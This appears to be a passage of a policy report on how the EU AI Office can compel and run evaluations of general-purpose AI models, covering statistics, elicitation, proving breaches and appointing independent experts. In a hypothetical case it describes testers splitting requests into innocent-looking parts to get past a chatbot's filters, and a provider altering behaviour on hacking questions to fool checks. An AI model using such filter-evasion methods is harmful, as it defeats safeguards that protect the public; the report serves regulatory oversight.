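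The usual precaution is version pinning, or fixing one version for the whole evaluation. The decision should name that version and its settings, including the hidden instructions, filters, tools and numerical precision, since changing any of these can change the results. A cryptographic hash can identify the weights file, but it doesn't show that the API is running that file.

To check whether the regulator's API serves the same model that customers get, officials can open ordinary customer accounts, send the same prompts through both channels and compare the answers. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model will often give different answers to the same prompt, and officials need to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose they ask a question with a one-word answer 1,000 times through each channel, and one word appears in 50 per cent of the customer answers and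 56 per cent of the regulator's. If the channels were identical, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more general test that works on longer answers. With about 10 samples per prompt, it had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting various alterations to a model. They tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. Officials testing a closed model have no published weights to compare against, so they can only learn whether the two channels match each other.

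A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The provider may have updated a filter halfway through, or it may serve different versions in different regions, in which case there is no single "model on sale". A dishonest provider could also produce a match by altering the model's behaviour only on hacking questions. Officials should therefore include some prompts on the subject they are investigating and repeat the comparison during the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for such changes, which they call configuration drift.

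The version without safeguards is harder to verify because no customer can buy it. One partial check is to give both versions ordinary programming tasks that neither would refuse. If the version without safeguards does much worse, it is either a different model or a damaged one, and a low score on hacking tasks would be weak evidence of what the model on the market can do.

### How long the testers need

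For most test methods and most kinds of systemic risk, the 2025 Code of Practice suggests giving testers 20 business days or more. According to Appendix 3.4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this time covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get much less. They think one to three weeks is enough for evaluators to find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually not to design new methods, build software around the model or repeat failed tests.

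Before a release, every extra week of testing can delay the launch. That concern mostly disappears once the model is on sale, so the Commission has less reason to hurry than an evaluator working for the provider. But the provider still has to supply staff and computing capacity, and it may replace the model before a long evaluation ends.

Uuk wanted the Implementing Regulation to provide for longer periods where a model carries systemic risk, and to let the Commission extend an evaluation at any stage. Article 2 of the final text contains neither. The Commission can presumably adopt a second decision if it runs out of time, but it would be simpler to write the conditions for an extension into the first decision.

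Officials can do much of the work before they have access to the model. The best practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the steps of automated testing in order: choosing the objectives, designing the protocol, experimenting with ways of drawing out the model's abilities, writing the code, running it and debugging it. The AI Office could write and debug most of its code on an open-weight model while it waits for access. It could also write down in advance how it will analyse the results, which would make it harder for the provider to argue that officials kept testing until they found something.

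### Prompts, tools and effort settings

A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. The same model scored 83 per cent when the company took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers.

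Effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers, can have a similar effect, and so can tools. A model that can run code and read the error messages will usually do better on a hacking task than one that has to write the whole attack without testing it.

Test results also depend on how success is defined. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any given task, and its attempts are independent, it will solve about 67 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If a provider reported the first figure and a regulator the second, they would appear to disagree widely even though they had measured the same performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported five-attempt results for some tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks,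 and flexible token limits for its cybersecurity tests. A regulator has to collect such details before comparing results.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools it will have in expected use. The AI Office could reasonably hold itself to the same standard. Elicitation can also go too far. If six specialists spend three months building software around a model, their result is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do next week, though it may be a fair guide to what a hostile state could do.

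To find out why its result differs from the provider's, the Office should first repeat the provider's test with the provider's settings and then change one thing at a time. It should also develop its prompts on one set of tasks and report results from a separate set. Otherwise it could try 30 prompts, keep one that scored highest by chance, and overstate the model's ability.

Low scores also need checking, because a broken task, a refusal or a faulty automatic grader can look like a lack of skill. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all three of which the Code also requires. Roughly, these mean that the test measures what it is supposed to, the result holds outside the test, and someone else could repeat it. A provider's experts will probably challenge a result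 on all three.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the provider reported that its model succeeds at 20 per cent of network attack tasks, and the Office finds 30 per cent. Whether the difference is real depends on the number of trials.

With 100 independent trials each, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 6.1 percentage points, where 0.25 is the success rate for both sets of trials combined. The observed 10-point gap is 1.6 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10 per cent of the time, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 400 trials each, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the same gap is 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that large about once in 900 comparisons.

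For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 20 and 30 per cent, each side needs about 290 trials. An observed gap of exactly 10 points becomes statistically significant at around 145 trials each, but 145 would be too few to plan for because the observed gap could easily be smaller than the true one. The Office can't add trials to a test the provider ran a year ago, but it can rerun that test with more trials.

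A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the Office can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attackers look for other ones.

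These figures assume that trials are independent, but trials of AI models often aren't. Ten attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together because the task is easy or hard. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). If the 400 trials were 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks, and *ρ* was 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 73 independent trials, and the gap between 20 and 30 per cent would no longer be significant. If 3,000 trials without a failure were 10 attempts at each of 300 prompts, they could be equivalent to as few as 300 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

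Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on popular AI tests with related questions, the correct standard error could be more than three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. A standard error three times as large corresponds to an effective sample about a ninth the size.

Each additional attempt at the same tasks helps less, so the Office should usually spend its budget on more tasks. If it can use the provider's tasks, it can compare results task by task, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities, if the Office has them, can reduce random variation in a test.

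Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If officials compare 20 unrelated scores at the 5 per cent level and there are no real differences, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. They should name the main comparison in advance and treat unexpected results in other comparisons as leads to test again.

### From a test result to a breach

Even a perfectly accurate test result does not establish a breach, because the AI Act does not prohibit dangerous capabilities. A model that finds security holes, for example, is useful to the people who repair them. The duties in Article 55 concern how well the provider tests for and reduces systemic risks, so the Commission has to show what the provider failed to do.

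Most of the evidence will come from comparing the test results with the provider's own risk report. Signatories to the Code send the AI Office a Model Report before release. In it, they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also include all relevant test results, an explanation of how they elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for many more samples.

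Suppose the Office finds that the model succeeds at 30 per cent of network attack tasks. The legal meaning depends on what the report contains:

- The report gives 20 per cent, but the same test with the same settings now gives 30. Either the provider tested a different version or its figure was wrong, and the Office should demand the original logs.
- The report gives 20 per cent, and the same settings give 20 again, but a higher effort setting gives 30. The provider reported honestly but may not have tested hard enough.
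- The report gives 30 per cent and explains which safeguards make that acceptable. The capability is no news, and the case depends on whether the safeguards work.

Judging safeguards is harder than judging test scores because the Act sets no maximum failure rate. Measure 5.1 of the Code calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model. To decide which answers count as failures, the Office can use the model specification, in which a signatory describes how the model should behave and which topics it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the specification is meant to help the Office assess whether safeguards are appropriate, so it should include details such as whether a ban on help with bomb-making still permits general information about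 bombs. Without that detail, a provider could dismiss many supposed failures as intended behaviour.

Some providers will have skipped part of the testing. The Code lets a signatory do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, if its benchmark scores are at most negligibly higher and the provider knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The Office can check that claim with fairly little work by running the benchmarks on both models.

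The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Because the Code is voluntary, departing from it isn't automatically a breach, though a signatory would have to explain what it did instead. If a provider never signed, the Commission has to argue directly from Article 55, but it would probably still use the Code as evidence of the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations globally.

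To impose a fine, the Commission also has to prove that the infringement was intentional or negligent (*Article 101*, European Commission text). A test of the model can't show either, so the Commission needs records of what the provider's staff knew and decided. Writing about audits, Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that tests of a model in isolation can't verify every safety claim, because risk also depends on the company's hardware and governance.

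The Commission can request mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, even if the provider has broken no rule. Article 93(1)(a), which covers measures to comply with the Act, refers to the duties in Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not to those in Article 55. For a dangerous model, the Commission would therefore have to rely on point (b), or on point (c), which covers restricting or withdrawing the model.

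### Thresholds that the provider chose

The Act sets no numerical limit on how good a model can be at hacking. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each signatory defines its own risk tiers based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the signatory from proceeding until it has reduced the risk.

This gives the Commission a standard that the provider can hardly call unreasonable, but it also gives providers a reason to set their thresholds high or describe them vaguely. It is easier to make a finding against a cautious company whose top tier starts at 25 per cent than against a careless one whose top tier starts at 60 per cent.

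The Code limits this in several ways. Tiers must be measurable, and the provider must justify them. At least one must lie above the model's current level, so a provider can't claim that its model has already reached the top tier. The provider must finalise its framework, the document that contains the tiers, at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Later versions need a changelog explaining what changed and why, so officials can see whether the provider moved a threshold just after a bad result.

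These rules are mostly about process. The Office can still challenge a threshold on substance by arguing that a provider which tolerates so much risk is not mitigating it as Article 55 requires. It would then have to say what level would have been low enough, and it has no official figure to cite. Comparing several providers' thresholds would help, but it would also show companies with strict thresholds that they could loosen them.

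The safety margin may be easier to challenge. Signatories must allow for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests missed something. Suppose a provider's top tier starts at 25 per cent and its model scored 20 per cent in 100 independent trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 per cent, so the Office could argue, without running any tests itself, that the provider's result does not rule out that the model had already reached the top tier.

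### One case, from the order to a finding

Suppose the chatbot's provider is that company. It has signed the Code, and its framework requires stronger safeguards once a version without refusals or filters succeeds at 25 per cent of network attack tasks. Its Model Report gives the score of 20 per cent, from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and the block rate of 995 in 1,000 for the version on sale.

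The Commission adopts the access decision, and the provider opens the API on time. In the first week, officials find no difference between the regulator's channel and a customer account. They then repeat the provider's 100 tasks with the same settings and get 22 per cent. The difference from the provider's reported score is well within the range of chance, and the provider reported its result honestly.

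Next they run 400 new tasks with 10 attempts at each. With the provider's settings, the model succeeds 21 per cent of the time, so the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones. With the highest effort setting that customers can buy, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, is about 27 to 33 per cent, which is entirely above the provider's threshold.

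The safeguard test results follow the same pattern. When officials send the provider's 1,000 prompts again, six get through instead of five. But after two weeks of work, skilled testers find a way to split requests into innocent-looking parts, which gets 120 of 300 new prompts past the filters. The provider's records show that an engineer suggested testing the highest effort setting before release, and that a manager dropped the idea to save time.

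The Office now has a reasonable case. It would conclude that the provider's evaluation was not state of the art, because it left out a setting that customers could use, and that the provider kept selling a model above its own threshold without the safeguards its framework required. The manager's decision is evidence of negligence. Before the Commission issues preliminary findings, the Office could let the provider check the technical account for factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

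The case could still fail at several points:

| What the Commission has to show | How the provider could answer |
|---|---|
| The tests used the model on sale | Most European customers had a version with a newer filter |
| The score reflects a real danger | The simulated networks had no defenders, and real ones do |
| The provider's tests fell short at the time | The highest effort setting came out after the risk assessment |
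| The risk comes from this model | Attackers can already download an open-weight model that scores as well |
| The safeguards were inadequate | Account monitoring would have stopped the testers within an hour |
| The provider was at fault | An external evaluator had approved the test plan |

The answer about monitoring may be the most troublesome, because the Commission's own order could have created the problem. Testers need accounts that the provider won't suspend, but suspending suspicious accounts is one of the provider's safeguards. If the Office tested only through exempt accounts, it has shown that the filters fail, but not that an attacker would have had time to exploit the failure. The Office could repeat the successful attacks from ordinary accounts and record how long each account lasts before the provider suspends it. The decision should reserve time for this.

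The answer about effort settings would change the charge more than refute it, because signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a model's capabilities have materially changed. A provider that added a more powerful setting without retesting would have to explain why. The answer about open-weight models is serious if true, since a filter on one product does little when the same help is free elsewhere. But the Office can check it by running the same 400 tasks on the open-weight model.

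If the Commission can prove everything except fault, it can't impose a fine for the infringement. It could still request stronger filters under Article 93(1)(b), and a provider that intentionally or negligently failed to comply would face a fine for that.

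## Appointing independent experts

Article 92(2) of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. An appointed expert must meet the same criteria as the panel's members: expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The expert only tests the model, and the Commission must still make any finding or impose any fine itself.

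### Why use outsiders

The main reason to appoint independent experts is their specialist skill. The AI Office needs people who break into networks for a living to find out whether a chatbot helps others do it, and virologists to find out whether it helps make a pathogen. It may need the virologists for only a few weeks a year, so employing all these specialists permanently makes little sense. An outside team may also already have test tasks and software that officials would take months to build.

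Independent experts can also make an evaluation more credible. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessments bring independence, varied methods and credibility that a company's internal tests often lack. The AI Office is already independent of the provider, so experts add less independence to its tests than they would to the company's own. They are more useful for answering the criticism that officials lacked expertise.

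Using outside experts also carries risks. The people who know these models best have often worked for a provider or hope to. Each additional person who sees a model's internals could leak them. If the Office always relies on the same few organisations, it may lose the ability to check their work, so it needs enough expertise of its own to recognise a bad evaluation.

### Three routes to an appointment

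Article 4 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation provides three ways to appoint experts. The first is a public call for expressions of interest, which the Commission can use to set up a standing list. It can later pick experts from that list without another selection procedure. Appointments would then be quick, but only once the list exists. The AI Office already has a Network of Evaluators, which the Commission describes as bringing together research institutions, businesses and public bodies. But organisations joined it by giving their consent at one of two workshops, so it is no substitute for a vetted list.

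The second route is to appoint members of the scientific panel directly. This should be the fastest, because the Commission has already checked their expertise and independence. However, in its call for panel members, the European Commission (2025) specified that they serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities. If the same rule applied to an evaluation, a professor could not pass the work to her laboratory, and one person can hardly run 4,000 attempts at network attacks and read the transcripts. Panel members therefore seem better suited to leading a team of officials or reviewing a contractor's results. The call also created a reserve list of qualified candidates who did not get a seat, but Article 4(2) covers only members, so the Commission would have to appoint anyone on that list by another route.

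The third route, procurement under the EU's Financial Regulation, lets the Commission hire whole organisations with their own staff and equipment, but it is slow. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, announced in February 2026 that it was part of the winning bid for a tender the Commission had launched in 2025 (SecureBio, 2026). A provider could easily replace a model in that time, so the Commission needs contracts in place before a case arises.

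### The independence test

Article 3(1) of the Implementing Regulation tells the Commission what to take into account when it judges an expert's independence:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

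The expert must also make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment. None of the listed ties automatically disqualifies an expert, and the Commission can look back further than a year because that period is only a minimum.

The list includes earlier appointments, which is odd because the test concerns independence from providers, not from the Commission. The worry may be that an expert who repeatedly tests one company's models will grow close to its staff. But earlier appointments also give an expert experience, and the Regulation does not specify how the Commission should weigh this against the risk to independence.

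In his feedback on the draft for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk called these criteria narrower and weaker than those of EU agencies that assess medicines and food. He proposed a stricter system, to be phased in:

| Rules | Period before appointment | Effect of past ties |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing Regulation | At least 12 months for contracts | The Commission takes them into account |
| European Medicines Agency | 3 years | Restrictions on experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry, including as consultants or strategic advisers |
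| European Food Safety Authority | 5 years | Experts must declare jobs, investments, consultancy, research funding and other interests |
| Institute's proposal, until 2 August 2028 | None | No restriction |
| Institute's proposal, after that date | 12 months | A conflict of interest with any provider excludes the expert |
| | 12 to 36 months | Only ties to the provider under evaluation count, and they need not exclude the expert |

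According to Uuk, the medicines agency excludes experts with ties from the past three years, while the food authority requires experts to disclose ties from the past five. A regulator loses few candidates by requiring a long disclosure period, so the Commission could ask for five years of history even if rejecting everyone with a recent tie would leave it with too few experts.

Uuk proposes a lenient first phase because very few people are qualified, and many of them work for providers. He would still bar current ties in every phase, including those of close family members, and publish declarations covering three years. But the first phase would be looser than the Regulation in one respect. An engineer could leave an AI company on Friday and start testing its model for the Commission on Monday. That seems too generous for a case that may end in a fine. The provider would object just as strongly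 if the engineer had come from a rival. The Office could let people who recently left AI companies build its testing tools and have others run the tests.

The final text requires a declaration of interest, which Uuk had found missing from the draft, but omits the 12-month ban he wanted on experts joining a provider after an appointment. This omission is probably the most serious gap in Article 3, because the prospect of a well-paid job can influence an expert at least as much as a job that ended two years ago. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people moving from industry into auditing and for those moving back.

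*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a case from voluntary testing in which one of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The assessment followed a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. One item on the checklist is whether evaluators simultaneously work for the provider. The recorded answer was "No", which was accurate but did not cover the job talks. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. An expert appointed by the Commission who held job talks during the evaluation would presumably break the duty to remain independent, but Article 3 does not prevent the expert from starting talks once the appointment ends.

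### Applying the test to a small field

The case of the chatbot that might help people break into company networks shows how awkward the choice could be. Suppose four candidates are available:

| Candidate | How Article 3 applies | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that tested the provider's previous model eight months ago | The contract falls within the 12 months | Choose another firm if there is one; otherwise have an official repeat its main tests |
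| A university group that gets free computing from a rival provider | This may count as shared resources | Appoint the group only if it can do without the computing |
| An engineer who left the provider 14 months ago and still owns its shares | The job is outside the minimum period, but the shares are a current interest | Refuse unless the engineer sells the shares |
| A security company that has never worked for an AI provider | No relevant ties | Appoint it, together with someone who knows language models |

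A typical candidate will have had a recent contract with the provider under investigation. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience by testing models at the providers' invitation, and this kind of access normally comes with a contract. If the Commission treated every recent contract as disqualifying, it would exclude some of the best-known evaluators from cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The words "take into account" allow it to appoint an evaluator despite a recent contract, but it would have to explain why that contract did not matter.

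The same problem arises with the panel. Seven of the 60 members listed by the European Commission also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues), which lists METR and Apollo Research among their employers. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so an employer's contract may not count as the member's own. The Commission should probably count it anyway, because employees know which companies their organisation depends on.

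Evaluators may depend on providers for access as well as money. Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator may soften its conclusions for fear that the company won't invite it back. This pressure is weaker in a compelled evaluation, because the provider has no say in whether the Commission appoints the same evaluator again. But the evaluator may still want voluntary access to the provider's next model. Uuk noted that a focus on contracts misses ties like this, as well as research funding and seats on advisory boards.

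### The provider's right to comment

In April 2026 CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert. It said a provider may know things the Commission doesn't, such as an expert's links to a competitor or a past lawsuit. The Commission accepted this point. Under Article 3(5) of the final text, a provider may submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an appointed expert does not meet the criteria. These include competence as well as independence, so a provider can also object that an expert is unqualified.

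This right lets the provider comment on the choice of experts but not veto it. Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection, and it sets no deadline for a reply. It also does not expressly require the Commission to tell the provider who the experts are before they start, although the right would be of little use otherwise.

A provider is unlikely to get an expert removed. Under Article 3(6)(c), the Commission may, but need not, end an appointment if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. (The clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, but they are in paragraph 5, which looks like a drafting slip.) The standard is lower under point (a), where a material change in the expert's circumstances is enough if it puts their independence in "serious doubt". An old conflict that the expert failed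 to declare fits neither rule well, because nothing has changed since the appointment and the provider may not have conclusive proof. Uuk had proposed that the Commission be required to revoke the appointment in this situation.

A high bar for disqualifying experts makes sense because, if reasonable suspicion were enough, a provider could object to one expert after another until nobody suitable was left. The field is small, so this might happen quickly.

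But the EU courts apply a more demanding standard to the Commission. In *August Wolff* (2019), the European Medicines Agency had given a leading role in its scientific review of an oestrogen cream to an employee of the German medicines authority, which was fighting the manufacturer in court over the same product. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision, holding that a company need not prove actual bias if there is a legitimate doubt about impartiality that nobody can dispel. The Commission could therefore reject an objection to an expert under Article 3(6)(c) and still lose in court. It would be wise to replace an expert on much weaker evidence than the Regulation demands.

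### Panel members and experts who test competitors

CCIA Europe also objected to appointing panel members directly. It argued that the panel's job is to warn and advise the AI Office, that the Act does not task it with evaluating models, and that combining these roles could create conflicts. It wanted the experts to be independent of the Commission and the AI Board and to be selected through open procurement.

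The legal part of this objection is weak, because Article 92(2) expressly mentions experts from the panel. It also makes little sense to require full independence from the Commission when the expert tests a model on its behalf. The Act requires independence from providers. A provider's protection against unfair treatment by the Commission is its right to reply and go to court.

The worry about combining roles is more serious. A panel member who voted for an alert about a model has already said there is reason to suspect it. If the Commission then appoints that member to test the model, the provider can argue that the outcome was settled in advance, and *August Wolff* would help its case. A milder form of the problem already exists. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests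 to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. Writing a question is not the same as prejudging the answer, but with 60 members to choose from, the Commission could easily avoid appointing anyone who worked on those requests or supported an alert about the model.

CCIA Europe was also concerned that the draft let a single expert evaluate several competing providers. It feared that trade secrets would leak between companies and that uniform advice would make the models more vulnerable. The final text does not forbid the practice. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must consider their earlier appointments, but neither rule stops an expert from remembering one provider's methods while evaluating a competitor.

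In many industries, though, competitors use the same testers. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and security testers. Results are also easier to compare when one expert tests several models with the same methods, which helps the Commission treat providers equally. And if each expert could work on only one provider's models, the Commission would quickly run out of experts.

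The risk of uniform testing deserves more attention than the risk of leaks. If one team tests every major model and has a blind spot, the models may all end up with the same undetected weakness. The Commission could reduce this risk by rotating teams or asking a second team to attack a sample of the models the first team found safe.

### Evaluators hired by the provider

The experts discussed so far work for the Commission, whereas the external evaluators mentioned in the Code of Practice work under an agreement with the provider. These evaluators usually work before a model's release and help the provider meet its duties under Article 55. The Commission can treat their reports as evidence, but hiring them doesn't protect a provider from an evaluation under Article 92.

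The AI Office is developing a way to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop expressly excluded the requirements for panel members and for experts the Commission appoints itself. A good score would therefore not qualify an organisation for either role.

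According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and the skills to test for it. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations at a workshop responded positively on the whole, but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the current views of the Commission's AI Office, which may change.

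A score could matter even without a licensing system. If a provider relied on a low-scoring evaluator, the Office would have grounds to give the results little weight, and perhaps to order its own tests. The Office says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system, which suggests that it may keep some of it private. That would make the system harder to game, but also harder for a rejected evaluator to challenge. The Office also chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so many of them could be scored under the criteria they discussed, which is slightly uncomfortable.

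Other proposals set stricter conditions for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Under its proposed conditions, frontier AI companies could not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and the evaluators' pay could not depend on their findings. The company could still pay them an ordinary fee.

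Bak-Coleman criticises the Forum's separate checklist, AEF-1, because it doesn't expressly bar a competitor of the provider under test from controlling the evaluator. He cites Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI's models and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation handles this situation better because it requires independence from every provider, not only the one under test.

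The AI Office plans another workshop in January 2027, on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks who should grade these evaluators and mentions the Office as a possibility. It also raises cooling-off periods, rotation of individual evaluators, and how to credit work that confidentiality agreements keep out of public view, which may include an evaluator's most relevant experience.

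### Who could do the work

The AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models is small. It had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), and an official told Soares that month that it had 38. If each evaluation needed a team of six, like the one Apollo planned for its OpenAI pilot, the unit could run six at once, but nobody would be left to read incident reports or providers' risk assessments. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

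The Office also took a long time to fill its senior technical posts. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the job of running the safety unit had been vacant since the Office was set up in June 2024. Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job in December 2025. The Office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point. According to the advertisement for that post, quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would focus particularly on testing and evaluating general-purpose models.

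Alessandro Abate, a professor who works on the verification and control of systems with random behaviour, has since become the adviser, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. In early November the Commission's website still listed him as a member of the scientific panel, though the page may have been out of date. If he holds both positions, the Commission should not appoint him as an independent expert, because he would be checking the work of an office he advises.

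Contractors provide much of the remaining capacity. The AI Office put out a €9,080,000 tender for technical assistance in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium that won the first lot. Other members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes three years of work on threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, is working on sociotechnical risks. In November, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*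 that the programme Capgemini is joining could lead to mandatory audits before the most capable models are deployed. Such mandatory audits would require a change in the law.

The tender is modest for its purpose. If the six lots were equal and all ran for three years, each would receive about €500,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with some internal access costs $1 million or more, so each lot could pay for roughly one audit every two years if its contractor did nothing else. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded a £2.3 million contract for a fund to buy outside evaluations over about five months (Contracts Finder, 2025), which is more than a quarter of the EU tender's total value.

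It isn't clear that these contractors can already test a model in an enforcement case. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice refers to evaluations under Article 92, and the Commission could argue that the tender satisfies the procurement route in Article 4(3). But when it investigated a provider, it would still have to check each contractor's ties to that provider under Article 3. Large consultancies may find this check difficult to pass, since they often install AI companies' products for their clients.

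It is hard to say how many organisations could do the work. A British contract for research and evaluations on AI's cyber and autonomous abilities attracted 18 bids in 2025, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Together with the 19 organisations at the AI Office's workshop, this suggests that dozens of groups are interested. But a bid doesn't prove competence, and organisations in the field are often connected to each other or to public bodies. GovAI, for example, belongs to the FAR.AI consortium, and one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, sits on the scientific panel. SecureBio develops similar tests for the US government. These links make it harder for the Commission to find a second opinion that is truly separate from the first, though they don't make anyone dependent on a provider.

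Access has been a bottleneck as well as expertise. In July, just before the Commission gained the power to order access, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

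## Keeping the provider's secrets and the regulator's tests confidential

An evaluation can expose both the provider's secrets and the regulator's. Officials and experts may see the model's weights, source code and training methods. The provider usually runs the computers that host the model, so it may see every question the testers ask.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem. The evaluator needs something from the model's owner that the owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs something from the evaluator that the evaluator wants to keep private.

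A provider may hide its training data for commercial reasons or to avoid copyright claims, but an evaluator needs the data to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. Test questions create the reverse conflict, though less directly. The regulator wants to keep them secret, and the provider has no real need to read them. But the provider wants assurance that the testers are keeping within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch everything they do, which would reveal the questions.

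### What the law requires of officials and experts

The AI Act's Article 78 obliges the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, including source code. Authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

The Commission will want to keep its transcripts and results for as long as the provider can challenge them in court, which could be years. It rarely needs a copy of the model's weights for that long. If the provider keeps a sealed copy of the tested version and the Commission keeps a cryptographic hash of that version, the Commission can delete its own copy when the tests end.

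An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that "strictly necessary" sets too high a bar for regulators, partly because the Act doesn't define it. This worry seems overstated for model evaluations, because Article 78 ties necessity to the exercise of the authority's powers. The Commission should meet the test if it can explain why shallower access wouldn't be enough, but a reluctant provider could still dispute whether the access is strictly necessary.

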